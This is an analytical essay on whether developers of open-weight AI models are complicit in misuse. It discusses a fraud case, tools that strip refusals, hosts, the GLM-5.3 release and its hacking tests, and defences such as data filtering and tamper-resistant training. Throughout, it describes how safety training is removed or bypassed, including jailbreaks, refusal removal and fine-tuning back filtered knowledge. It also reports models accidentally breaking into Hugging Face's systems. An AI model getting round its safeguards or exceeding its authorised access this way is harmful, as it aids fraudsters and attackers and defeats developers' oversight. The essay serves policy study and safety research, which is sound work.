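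A helper can be complicit without sharing the wrongdoer's purpose. Other philosophers, such as Christopher Kutz, tie complicity to an intention to take part in a joint action. Lepora and Goodin reply that people often contribute to a project from outside, as when a householder gives money to a Scout troop without joining it. On their view, a complicit person must answer for the contribution but may be able to justify it. An aid agency that supplies a warlord because people would otherwise starve contributes to his wrongs but may still be doing the right thing.

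*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of the book, sets out their way of grading blame as a formula:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility depends on how freely the helper acted and how much he knew. Badness depends on how wrong the main act was. Contribution depends on, among other things, how essential the help was, how close it came to the harm and whether the helper could have reversed it. A bank teller who opens a vault at gunpoint scores zero for responsibility, which makes both halves of the formula zero. A developer that deplores fraud scores zero only for shared purpose, which doesn't affect the first half of the formula.

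Nobody can measure these quantities, and *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, a review of the book, calls the framework helpful but "a bit clunky". The framework does make clear why forbidding misuse is an incomplete defence. It also gives the developer some mitigation, because two other people's free acts stand between the release and the pensioner's loss, and the developer's help was less essential if the fraudster could have done as well with another model. But the developer can't reverse the release, which counts against it. *On complicity and compromise* (2017), Lepora and Goodin's short account of their book, also counts frequency, and one release can contribute to a great many frauds.

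The same summary of the book contrasts a researcher who improves a facial recognition algorithm with consultants who install a biometric database for an oppressive government. The researcher contributes to later abuses without taking part in them and may not be to blame, while the consultants are full partners in the wrong. The developer in the pensioner's case resembles the researcher, but it would resemble the consultants if it had helped fraudsters fine-tune the model.

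### When the helper does not know the wrongdoer

In one of Lepora and Goodin's examples, you give Sam a match knowing that he will use it to kill someone. The developer knows only that some of the people who download its model will commit crimes, not which ones.

Suppose a locksmith teaches an evening class on opening locks. Most of her students are apprentices and hobbyists, and one later becomes a burglar. She enabled his burglaries, but few people would blame her for them. If a student tells her he wants to get into his former wife's flat and she keeps teaching him, she is complicit in what he does there. She could have refused him without depriving the other students of anything.

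A developer of open-weight models has no contact with the people who download them, so it can't fairly be blamed for failing to notice one who intends harm. For the same reason, it can't refuse that person access later. It has to decide before release whether to make the weights available to everyone or to no one.

A developer who publishes weights doesn't know who will use them, just as a man who leaves a loaded gun on a park bench doesn't know who will find it. If a small child picks up the gun and shoots somebody, the man has come close to causing the death himself, because the child doesn't understand what she is doing. If an adult picks it up and commits a murder, then under Hart and Honoré's principle the murder is the adult's. Even so, the man did something badly wrong by leaving the gun there, and this would be true even if nobody had touched it. Not knowing who would come along doesn't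 excuse him, because the danger was obvious. The comparison is unfair to developers in one respect, because publishing weights does some good and leaving a gun on a bench does none.

The closest comparison is with a chemist who publishes a method for making a useful compound but leaves out a further step that she realises would produce a poison. A reader works out the step and posts it, and someone else uses the complete method to kill. Like the developer, the chemist releases her work to strangers and can't take it back. Leaving out the step was a real precaution if it was hard to discover, but she can't rely on the omission for much if any competent student could work it out in an afternoon. However, the poisoner still needs equipment and skill, whereas a fraudster using a model without its safety training gets some of the skill from the model.

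A helper who knows the wrongdoer must answer for helping him, while one who does not must answer for exposing other people to a risk. Whether exposing them was wrong depends on how likely and serious the harm was and on what honest users gained. Not knowing who the wrongdoers are does not make the risk small. If one user in a hundred thousand turned to fraud, a model with a million users would help ten fraudsters, even though any given user would almost certainly be honest.

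### Makers of removal tools

Weidmann defended his removal tool to Stokel-Walker by saying that it only makes a model answer. This is accurate, and it shows that he need not want anyone to be harmed. But someone can be complicit without wanting harm, and answers are what the fraudster is looking for. The developer could describe its own product just as innocently, as a model that turns one piece of text into another.

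Weidmann's better argument is that most of the demand for stripped models comes from legitimate research. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese report on Stokel-Walker's article, includes this claim. It is hard to check because people can download many of these models without stating a purpose. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, agrees that security professionals can use unrestricted models to investigate weaknesses, but he also thinks the models naturally attract criminals. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks that the potential benefits do not outweigh the risks, and that whoever releases such a model loses control of it.

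A removal tool is more closely connected with misuse than the original model. The developer's model can draft letters and summarise reports with its safety training intact, while the tool exists to remove the safeguard that would have hindered the fraudster. The tool's maker can also contribute to harm through models built after he wrote it. Still, he never handles the copy the fraudster uses, and somebody else has to choose a model, remove its safety training and share it. He is less responsible in the pensioner's case than the stranger who did those things, but he can't avoid responsibility by saying that the tool only produces answers.

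Andrew Arditi is another step removed from any fraud. He and his colleagues explained in a 2024 paper how refusal works inside a model, which people need to know to build stronger safeguards, and other people turned the finding into convenient software. His position is much like the chemist's. He told Stokel-Walker, "I honestly feel a bit torn" about stripped models. Stokel-Walker reports that Arditi wants researchers to look for a middle course between models that developers control completely and models with almost no restrictions. Such a course would test Weidmann's argument from research, because a security analyst may need a model that will discuss malware but doesn't need the same model to help with bank fraud.

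### Hosts

GitHub, which hosts the code of Weidmann's tool, told the Financial Times that it bans content that directly supports unlawful attacks already under way. It does not ban code merely because someone could use it to develop malware, since it says such code has "educational value" and a net benefit for people who work in security, The Irish Times reports. This rule distinguishes directly supporting an attacker from enabling unknown people, some of whom may attack. GitHub justifies allowing the latter by its benefit, so the justification depends on whether that benefit is real. The benefit of studying malware is well established among security professionals, but it does not automatically extend to a tool that also makes a model help with fraud.

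Alice did not tell GitHub about its findings before sharing them, so GitHub could not have acted on them earlier. GitHub has known about them since, and it is fair to ask the company whether its rule suits removal tools.

Hugging Face hosts the stripped models themselves. In October 2026 it took down the version of GLM-5.3 that was advertised for hacking, but Stokel-Walker found another derivative, still available, that was described as "built for offensive cybersecurity". Its creators claimed to have tested it by generating ransomware and programs that record what people type. Audnai's second stripped GLM-5.3 also stayed up, and by the uploader's own account it refused only 7.5 per cent of harmful requests. Users had to accept conditions before downloading it, but criminals can do that too.

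These advertisements may exaggerate, but the original model is capable enough for the danger to be real. Anthropic found in September that GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser weaknesses in 12 per cent of attempts.

Hugging Face could defend a rule based on how people advertise their models. An uploader who promotes a model for crime invites others to commit it, while one who offers an unrestricted model only enables them. But "offensive" is ambiguous in computer security, because companies hire specialists to attack their own systems and find weaknesses. An uploader could also easily evade the rule by deleting the advertisement and leaving the model unchanged. Nor does the rule explain why one advertised model was removed and another stayed.

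Lepora and Goodin allow that a person who wilfully overlooks a wrong may not be complicit if he contributes nothing to it. Hugging Face can't rely on this, because it supplies the files. It also can't rely on someone else's intervening act as easily as the developer can. The developer published its weights once and lost control of them, whereas Hugging Face contributes again with every download and can stop at any time.

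Woodward accepts that determined criminals could remove models' safety training themselves, but sees a difference between that and distributing the stripped models to everybody. A host can't examine every upload closely, and it may have had no reason to notice the copy used to defraud the pensioner. If the police identified that copy and the host left it up, the next victim would have a stronger complaint against the host than against the developer, which has no power to take it down.

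## Whether releasing the weights is itself a wrong

The developer in the pensioner's case chose to publish the weights, though it did not remove the model's safety training or write to the pensioner. Critics of open release regard publishing the weights as a wrong in itself. If they are right, the developer is like the man who left a loaded gun on a park bench, in that it did wrong when it published them, whether or not anyone later misused the model.

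The argument against release has five premises:

1. Somebody will almost certainly remove the model's safety training.
2. The stripped model will add serious harm to what people could already do with other models and tools.
3. The developer cannot undo the release.
4. The developer could share the model in a less dangerous way.
5. What people gain from having the weights themselves does not outweigh the added harm.

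If all five are true, the developer should not publish the weights. The argument is stronger for some models than for others, because the added harm depends on what a model can do and on what criminals can already get elsewhere. As criminals gain other options, a release that would have been reckless might add almost no harm a year later.

Hardly anyone disputes that safety training can be removed from open-weight models. Z.AI published GLM-5.3, a large model, in August 2026. *Open weights, no brakes* (Jeroen Vonk, 2026) puts the cost of removing its safeguards at about $1,200. Le Fil IA (2026), a machine-written French news service, reports that copies without the safeguards were circulating by the end of September.

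Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, objects that restricting the distribution of weights does not solve the problem, because safety training can also be removed from hosted models through a fine-tuning service. But a company can still delete an altered model that it hosts.

### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with other models and tools. Estimating it means comparing what happens if the developer publishes the weights with what happens if it does not. Counting the crimes committed with the model overstates the marginal risk, because some of those criminals would have succeeded with another model or none.

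Thousands of stripped models are already available, and many can write a plausible letter from a bank. If the fraudster would have sent the pensioner much the same messages using one of those, the release made no difference to her loss. But he also needed advice on what to say as she grew suspicious, and a more capable model may have been better at that.

Marginal risk is the right measure for a single decision, but it doesn't capture the combined effect of many. Each release adds to what people can already do, so the next developer measures its own release against a higher level of existing danger. If ten releases in a row each make fraud slightly easier, all ten developers can truthfully say they added little, although together they have made it much easier.

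Synthetic images of child sexual abuse are some of the clearest evidence that open weights add harm, because modified open-weight models are the most common tools for making them. Offenders have reason to prefer these models, since a company that hosts an image generator can block their requests and identify them. Defenders of open release can reply that offenders faked such images before AI existed, and that one more image model adds little now that several capable ones are available. A developer releasing a model today may be able to use the second reply, but the developers of the first capable models can't, and nobody can withdraw those models.

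For other harms, the evidence used to be much weaker. In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on communications policy, recommended against restricting open weights for the time being. It judged the evidence too weak either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, and wanted the government to monitor the risks and be ready to act. That was a reasonable reading of the evidence at the time. No AI model could build a sophisticated cyberattack from start to finish without human help until Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026.

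Open-weight models have since come close to the best hosted models at hacking. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute estimated in 2026 that they trailed by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The institute tested the models on 70 short tasks, the hardest of which usually need an expert with ten years' experience, and on attacks against simulated computer networks, one of which had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 matched hosted models released four months before it, and on the network attacks it matched those released about seven months before it.

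The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found GLM-5.2 about as capable at hacking as a hosted model released four months earlier. Alexander Barry of Epoch AI estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, is six to seven months behind hosted models.

Hosted models could do the same things several months earlier, but that short gap does not by itself show that an open release adds little, because the marginal risk depends on what criminals could get those models to do. If a hosted model's safeguards hold, most criminals gain its abilities only when somebody publishes an equally capable model. The release adds less if the safeguards can be bypassed, since criminals then already have some of those abilities. AISI therefore treats the gap as time for defenders to prepare. It tested the models on simulated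 networks that nobody was defending, so the results do not show how often they would succeed against a well-protected company.

A release can also add to marginal risk by making attacks cheaper, even if it gives no one a new ability. AISI calculated that one long attempt at attacking a simulated network cost roughly $85 with either of two hosted Anthropic models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which is also open-weight. V4-Pro was less capable at these attacks, but a criminal could make about seventy attempts with it for the price of one with either Anthropic model, and so may not need a model that usually succeeds.

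On the other side, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that security researchers can already find many of the flaws that advanced models find. That lowers the marginal risk from skilled attackers. The point applies less to people who have the motive but lack the skill. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports security researchers' concern that GLM-5.2 made advanced hacking cheaper and more accessible to such people.

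### The release of GLM-5.3

In mid-August 2026, Z.AI announced that its next model, GLM-5.3, was so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.AI had trained the model specifically to find such flaws by having it practise in controlled environments. In Z.AI's own comparison on ExploitBench, which tests how well models can turn known flaws into working attacks, only Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did better.

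During the delay, selected security partners could use the model under supervision. A researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly delaying a release of weights on safety grounds, according to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Z.AI said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Anyone with a downloaded copy could run the model without the screening and monitoring.

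Z.AI then published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets people modify and redistribute them freely. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.AI's temporary restrictions with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, where organisations must register before using the most capable models for security work. Before publishing the weights, Z.AI had identified the danger, trained the model in the dangerous skill and acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people changed or used the model.

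Anthropic published its own tests on 29 September. According to Vonk, GLM-5.3 built a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, which targeted a component of the Chrome browser. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had declined to release generally because of its hacking ability, succeeded in 56. That difference could easily be due to chance. In a second test, on other open-source software, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 per cent of tasks and Mythos Preview in 6 per cent, while GLM-5.2 and an older Claude model never did.

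An Anthropic researcher had GLM-5.3 look for flaws in a popular browser for a day, and personally spent less than an hour on the work. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the refusals of Z.AI's model between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in Anthropic's simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. Many attackers would therefore not have to remove GLM-5.3's safety training, and Z.AI could hardly blame a modifier for what those attackers did with it. Fasano and colleagues conclude that the weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious users can do, but add that the model can also help people who defend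 computer systems.

Anthropic sells hosted models that compete with GLM-5.3. It also had an interest in defending its caution over Mythos Preview, which would have looked unnecessary if GLM-5.3 were harmless. Both are reasons to look for confirmation elsewhere, and there is plenty about the model's abilities. CAISI had published an assessment on 17 September, which Fasano and colleagues quote as ranking GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models for hacking. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model.

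Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). This finding supports Anthropic's account of what the model can do, but does not establish how much criminals have gained from it.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, took up that question on 6 October. As Blanco (2026) summarises his case in *GLM-5.3*, the weights had by then been public for more than a month, and nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert thought that people who had predicted disaster would probably turn out to be wrong. He also argued that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos Preview itself had leaked in April. He thought such a leak would have led to more security incidents, but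 as an acceleration of existing trends.

Later that month, a wave of serious software flaws known as "Black October" came to light. On 30 October, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that he largely stood by his argument but was "nervous about it". He conceded that "fine" was too mild a word for the difficult and expensive period ahead for the software industry, and he gave more credit to those who had described the danger in measured terms. The flaws do not prove him wrong, because defenders also use AI to find flaws, and those that are disclosed can then be fixed.

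Lambert's evidence counts against the prediction of an immediate catastrophe, which would have been hard to miss. It counts much less against a prediction of more ordinary crime, because a victim rarely learns which model an attacker used, and an attacker with a private copy leaves no record with the developer. A quiet month after a feared release is some evidence of safety, so *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) went too far when it warned, before the release, that the absence of catastrophic misuse so far was no evidence of safety. But one month is little time to plan an attack, carry it out and have investigators trace it.

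Lambert also argues that a working exploit is only one part of an attack. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from anyone who visited it in Firefox, but a criminal would still have to bring victims to the page. Joshua Saxe, by contrast, argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds most cybercriminals back, and that a privately run model is dangerous because it can help with several, from breaking into a network to staying there undetected. If Saxe is right, tests of exploit-writing alone understate the marginal risk. Axios reported in August that researchers had found open-source AI agents being used in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, so attackers were already trying to use such tools before anyone could download GLM-5.3.

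The evidence supports a moderate charge against Z.AI. Releasing the weights probably made serious attacks cheaper and possible for more people, and the model's refusals were too weak to do much to prevent this. By the end of October 2026, the release had not caused the disaster that some people feared.

### Why it matters that release is permanent

People also value the permanence of open weights. Vonk runs models on a laptop because nobody can take them away, raise their price or quietly change them. AISI lists a dependable base that no provider can alter among the benefits. A hospital that has tested one version of a model on its own records has good reason to want the same version next year.

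This is a fair objection to treating permanence as bad in itself, but the premise is about what happens if the developer has misjudged the danger. A developer can't undo the release of a dangerous model, whereas if it holds back a safe one, it loses some months of benefit and can publish later. When the size of the harm is uncertain and evidence is arriving quickly, as it was for hacking in the summer of 2026, this difference favours waiting.

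The case for delay gets weaker once waiting stops producing new information or better defences. Two weeks was enough for Z.AI's partners to examine GLM-5.3, but probably not for software companies to fix every flaw such a model could find. Z.AI said that its models had already found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, and someone has to write, test and install a fix for each.

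### Less dangerous ways to share a model

A developer that keeps its weights private can still let many people use the model. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations through its Project Glasswing programme, and they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had anything similar. Epoch AI's *openai accidentally hacked hugging face*, written before the release of GLM-5.3's weights, describes a period when the strongest hacking abilities were available only through such programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI. Defenders got much of the benefit, and the companies could still cut off anyone who misused the models.

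The best counterexample comes from Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's models accidentally broke into in 2026. When Hugging Face's staff tried to investigate, safeguards stopped the leading American models from helping, so they used the open model GLM-5.2 instead. *when guardrails go wrong* presents the episode as proof that open models make defence easier, and argues more generally that openness "casts sunlight on technology and ultimately makes it safer".

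The episode does show that a hosted model can fail the people it should help, and a company under attack can't wait weeks for someone to approve its application. A hosted service could reduce the problem by approving defenders in advance. But the case supports a narrower conclusion than its supporters draw. Hugging Face managed with a model that was already public, so the case shows the value of having some capable open-weight model, not that developers should also release the weights of every more capable one.

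Some uses require access to the weights. Researchers can't study a model's internals through a chat window, and AISI's transparency team depends on open weights for part of its work. A developer could lend weights to vetted laboratories under contract, and Özcan and colleagues propose levels of openness that depend on how safe a model has proved to be. Neither arrangement would satisfy a small hospital or a hobbyist whom nobody has vetted, and a leak becomes more likely as more people hold copies.

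Gomes instead objects that restrictions move the danger elsewhere. People who can't get open weights will turn to informal channels and to suppliers in countries with little oversight, where nobody can watch what they do. He cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted AI chips, and a survey in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected or knew that staff were using forbidden AI tools. Both show that people get round rules, but the behaviour of chip buyers and of employees who want a convenient assistant is weak evidence of what a fraudster would do without a strong model. Some fraudsters would find another supplier, some would settle for a weaker model and a few would give up. A restriction reduces harm if enough of them fall into the last two groups.

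Gomes prefers checks built into the chips that run AI models, so that weights could circulate while the hardware enforced limits on their use. A developer deciding whether to publish this year can't rely on such checks, because the ordinary computers already in people's homes lack them.

### What openness is worth

Hosted models can provide some of the gains from research and defence, but independence from a handful of companies is much harder to get through them. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute regards preventing a mass concentration of power as the clearest argument for open models, according to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) similarly argues that restricting strong models through gated releases and export controls risks leaving AI in the hands of a few companies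 and US agencies, while drawing money and attention away from repairing the systems that attackers exploit.

The concern is practical for poorer countries. Gomes cites research that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the specialised chips needed for AI. The United States and China had 49 of the cloud regions with such chips, and the rest of the world had 52. A government that cannot train a model can download an open-weight one and adapt it to its own language and laws. With a hosted model, it has to send its data abroad and depend on a foreign company that may raise its prices or withdraw the service.

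In 2026 the argument over open models became a public dispute between Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who wants the United States to develop more of them, and Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, who favours a more cautious approach. Those who side with Huang fear control by a few firms, while those who side with Amodei point to what criminals can do with a model that nobody can monitor or withdraw.

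Both men's companies have a financial stake in the question. Nvidia gains when more organisations buy chips to run their own models, and Anthropic gains when they pay to use Claude. Lawfare relays a claim by an unnamed source close to the Trump administration that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open weights every few months. The claim is thinly sourced, but a ban would help companies whose customers might otherwise switch to a cheaper open model. These interests are a reason to check each side's evidence carefully, but they do not make either argument false.

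Nobody has measured the benefits well. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of what advanced open-weight models contribute to the economy, so they had to infer the contribution from neighbouring fields. They cite a projection that open-source software will add about 2.2 per cent to national economies in the long run. But open-source software is a poor guide here, because people can read and correct its code, whereas they can't read a model's weights in the same way.

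If a release's harms include only the crimes that older models could not have made possible, its benefits should include only the good that older models could not have done. A hospital that wants to summarise patient records can already choose from several capable open-weight models, and a slightly better one may make little difference. For an ordinary release, the added harm and benefit may both be small, in which case the developer has probably done nothing seriously wrong. The decision is harder for a model such as GLM-5.3, which gives defenders and attackers capabilities that neither could previously download.

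Even if a release does more good than harm overall, the benefits and harms can fall on different parties. The pensioner did not agree to bear a risk so that the hospital could save money. Societies accept many such risks, including those of road traffic, but they commonly require drivers to carry insurance for the people they injure. A developer could therefore be right to publish the weights and still owe something to the people harmed as a result.

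### The plea that somebody else would have released one

A developer may accept all this but argue that its decision made little difference because a competitor was about to publish an equally capable model. Lawfare makes a similar argument about government policy, calling the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and advising governments to spend more on security. That may be good advice for a government that can't control foreign developers, but a developer does control its own release, which is one of those that make the battle unwinnable.

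An example with invented numbers shows how much difference the plea can make. Suppose that 1,000 people a year try to defraud pensioners, and that 20 succeed without the developer's model but 50 succeed with it. Each successful fraudster defrauds one pensioner, and the attempts are spread evenly over the year. A competitor will publish an equally capable model in six months, whatever the developer does.

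If there were no competitor, there would be 40 victims over two years if the developer withheld the weights and 100 if it released them, so the release would add 60. With a competitor about to enter the market, many of those 60 people would lose their savings anyway. If the developer withheld the weights, there would be 10 victims in the first six months and 25 in each of the next three half-years, for a total of 85. The release would therefore add 15.

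| Situation (invented numbers, over two years) | Victims if the developer holds back | Victims if it publishes | Added by the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| No competitor | 40 | 100 | 60 |
| Even chance of an equal model in six months | 62.5 | 100 | 37.5 |
| Equal model certain in six months | 85 | 100 | 15 |

If a competitor would soon have published its own model, the developer can plead that 45 of the 60 victims would have been defrauded anyway. The developer is still responsible for the added harm to the 15 who lose their savings before the competitor's model arrives, and to more if the competitor might not publish. The plea would not help the developer if the competitor's model were weaker at fraud, or if the competitor offered it only as a hosted service with safeguards that worked.

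In practice, a competitor's model may arrive in much less than six months. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 about six weeks after Z.AI released GLM-5.2. CAISI found that Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2, which had been the most capable open-weight model for hacking in June. If the wait were six weeks, the release in the example would add only three or four victims. But Z.AI's own GLM-5.3 took the lead about a month after Kimi K3, and a developer can't excuse one release by pointing to the next one it has planned.

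The plea that a competitor would soon release a similar model reduces the benefits a developer can claim as well as the harm. If the competitor's model would do as much harm six months later, it would also do as much good, so the developer can count only six months of either. A release whose harm outweighs its benefits still does so when both are smaller. A developer that counts every hospital helped over two years, but only the victims of the first six months, is judging benefits and harms against different alternatives.

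Suppose next that two developers release equally capable models at the same time. Each can show that its own release added no victims, because the other model would have had the same effect. Yet 30 more people a year lose their savings than if neither model had been released. If making no difference were a complete excuse, neither developer would be to blame, and any developer could escape blame by making sure that another released an equally capable model at the same time. Each developer still supplied fraudsters with a tool, knowing that some would use it, and that remains true however many others did the same.

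A developer's choice can also influence its competitors, though the example assumes it doesn't. If one leading company withholds a model's weights on safety grounds, others may find it easier to do the same, and if it publishes them, others may feel pressure to follow. The Concordia researcher took Z.AI's two-week delay as a sign that Chinese developers were becoming more sophisticated about the risks of open weights. If Moonshot delays its next model for the same reason, Z.AI's decision will have affected Moonshot's release as well as its own.

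On the invented numbers, 25 pensioners lose their savings in the first six months after the release, and 15 of them would have kept their money without it. A pensioner defrauded in the third month therefore has a 60 per cent chance of being one of those 15, though nobody could tell her whether she is. If the fraud had happened a year later, the developer could say that the fraudster would have done just as well with the competitor's model. But he would still have used the developer's own, and the developer would still have to explain why it gave him the model.

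## What care a developer can take before release

If publishing weights is sometimes acceptable, a developer's blame for a particular release depends partly on how much care it took. It has to take most precautions before publication, while it still controls the model.

Some precautions change the weights and can hinder someone determined to undo them. Licences and warnings influence only people willing to follow them. Tests and staged access don't restrain anyone once the weights are public, but a developer can learn from them that it should delay or cancel the release.

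### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model. A developer can instead try to keep the model from learning it, by removing documents on a dangerous subject from the original training text. Someone who modifies the model then has to teach it the subject.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering knowledge related to biological weapons out of training data. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on filtered text. A program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspect words. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the main collection. A milder version used a second program in the last stage of training to keep flagged documents that were harmless. The filtered models did no better than chance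 on one test of the dangerous material, and filtering did not measurably harm their general knowledge.

The researchers then simulated an attack by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 rounds of updates, more than ten times as many as models with the best safeguards the team could add after the original training. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia articles also quickly defeated those later safeguards, but it did not restore the knowledge missing from the filtered models.

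Even a tenfold increase in resistance may offer little protection. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run a hundred rounds of fine-tuning can run a few thousand more at little extra cost. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing this filtering would take less than $100 of computing time for someone who already had suitable text.

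Getting the text may be harder. The biology documents used in the experiment came from a project that cost more than $200,000, and O'Brien and colleagues think assembling good material could cost a modifier tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. That would stop many people, but only one modifier has to succeed and upload the result.

Filtering training data gives little protection when the missing data is easy to find. Maiwald and colleagues left viral proteins out of the training data for specialised biology models, which made the models worse at predicting how mutations affect those proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the ability and cost about $80 even for the largest model.

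Developers may be able to make it harder to train dangerous knowledge into a released model. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered medical text out of the training data and also adjusted the weights repeatedly during the original training to make the model worse at predicting such text. Training a one-billion-parameter model to the level of an unfiltered one then took over 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone. This is a large gain, but the result covers a small model and a single subject.

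Filtering also can't stop a model from using information that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could answer questions about biological threats when given a passage containing the answer. Adding a second safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, prevented this. However, no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. The researchers point out that a person who can find the right passage may not need the model. Casper and colleagues suggest that a model that lacks knowledge of a field may be worse at finding the passage, as human novices are, but they knew of no direct test of this in large models.

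Other attempts at filtering have done less well. OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the text it used from several biology collections. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. With their refusals removed, the two performed about equally well on biology. Halving a collection is much weaker than removing a subject, because a model can often learn the same facts from the remaining half.

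Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering can work for whole fields of science, but not for narrow scientific topics or for general tendencies such as rudeness and willingness to comply. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the training documents, while a model can be rude or compliant without any precise knowledge.

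If they are right, filtering would have done almost nothing to protect the pensioner. A model learns to forge a bank's letter by reading genuine letters, and a developer could hardly remove all business correspondence from its training data. Hacking is harder to judge, because defenders and attackers need much of the same knowledge, and researchers don't yet know whether filtering can remove what helps attackers while keeping what defenders need.

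*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests that companies with hosted models could offer a filtered version to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users. A developer of open-weight models could similarly publish the filtered model's weights and host the full model. This would disadvantage honest researchers who need the missing knowledge but can't send their data to an outside company.

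### Training a model to resist tampering

A developer can also try to make safeguards harder to remove from a model that has already acquired dangerous knowledge. One method simulates a modifier's fine-tuning during safety training and adjusts the weights until the simulated attack fails. Inventors of such methods often report that the methods withstand thousands of rounds of hostile fine-tuning. According to Casper and colleagues, when other researchers attack them, the best last only several hundred rounds, and those that last longer tend to damage the model's knowledge and fluency.

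Hossain and colleagues applied seven of these defences to three models with about 8 billion parameters each. None reliably withstood a full-strength attack while leaving the model useful. The researchers then tried a much weaker attack, with at most 64 rounds of fine-tuning and only 2 per cent harmful examples. After they tuned one defence, Booster, against this attack, the harmfulness score of an attacked Qwen model fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Booster helped a Llama model much less, lowering its score from 0.56 to 0.41, and it failed on both models against the full-strength attack.

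A defence like this could help an insurance company that weakens a model's refusals by accident. It would hardly delay someone who set out to remove them, so a developer can't count it as protection against a fraudster.

### Testing the model that strangers will make

Developers often test safety by giving a model harmful requests and counting how many it refuses. The result describes the published version, but removing the safety training makes the model refuse less. A model that refuses every question about a poison may know nothing or a great deal about it, and its refusal rate is the same either way.

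A developer that tests only the published version of a model can miss the dangerous help it could give once its refusals are removed. In OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, the published version scored zero on one set of written questions about creating a biological threat because it refused to answer. After Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals and trained the model further, it scored higher than human experts.

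The team called its method malicious fine-tuning. They imagined a skilled attacker with at least a million dollars' worth of computing time but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. First they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut refusals to almost nothing without reducing its general abilities. To increase its knowledge of biology, they then trained it on specialist material and taught it to use a web browser better. To improve its hacking, they trained it on 264 practice challenges.

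On OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat the company's hosted model o3 only once, by one point. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its threshold for high risk. The altered model was generally better than the open-weight models available at the time, though often only slightly. The extra training hardly improved its hacking. It had never refused the hacking challenges, and most of its mistakes came from poor planning and tool use. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

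The researchers acknowledge that a real attacker might get more capability out of the model than they did, because their training sets were small, their tools were simple, and they did not restore the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. The weights also stay public while methods of improving models get better, so even a thorough test gives only a minimum estimate of what a modifier may eventually achieve.

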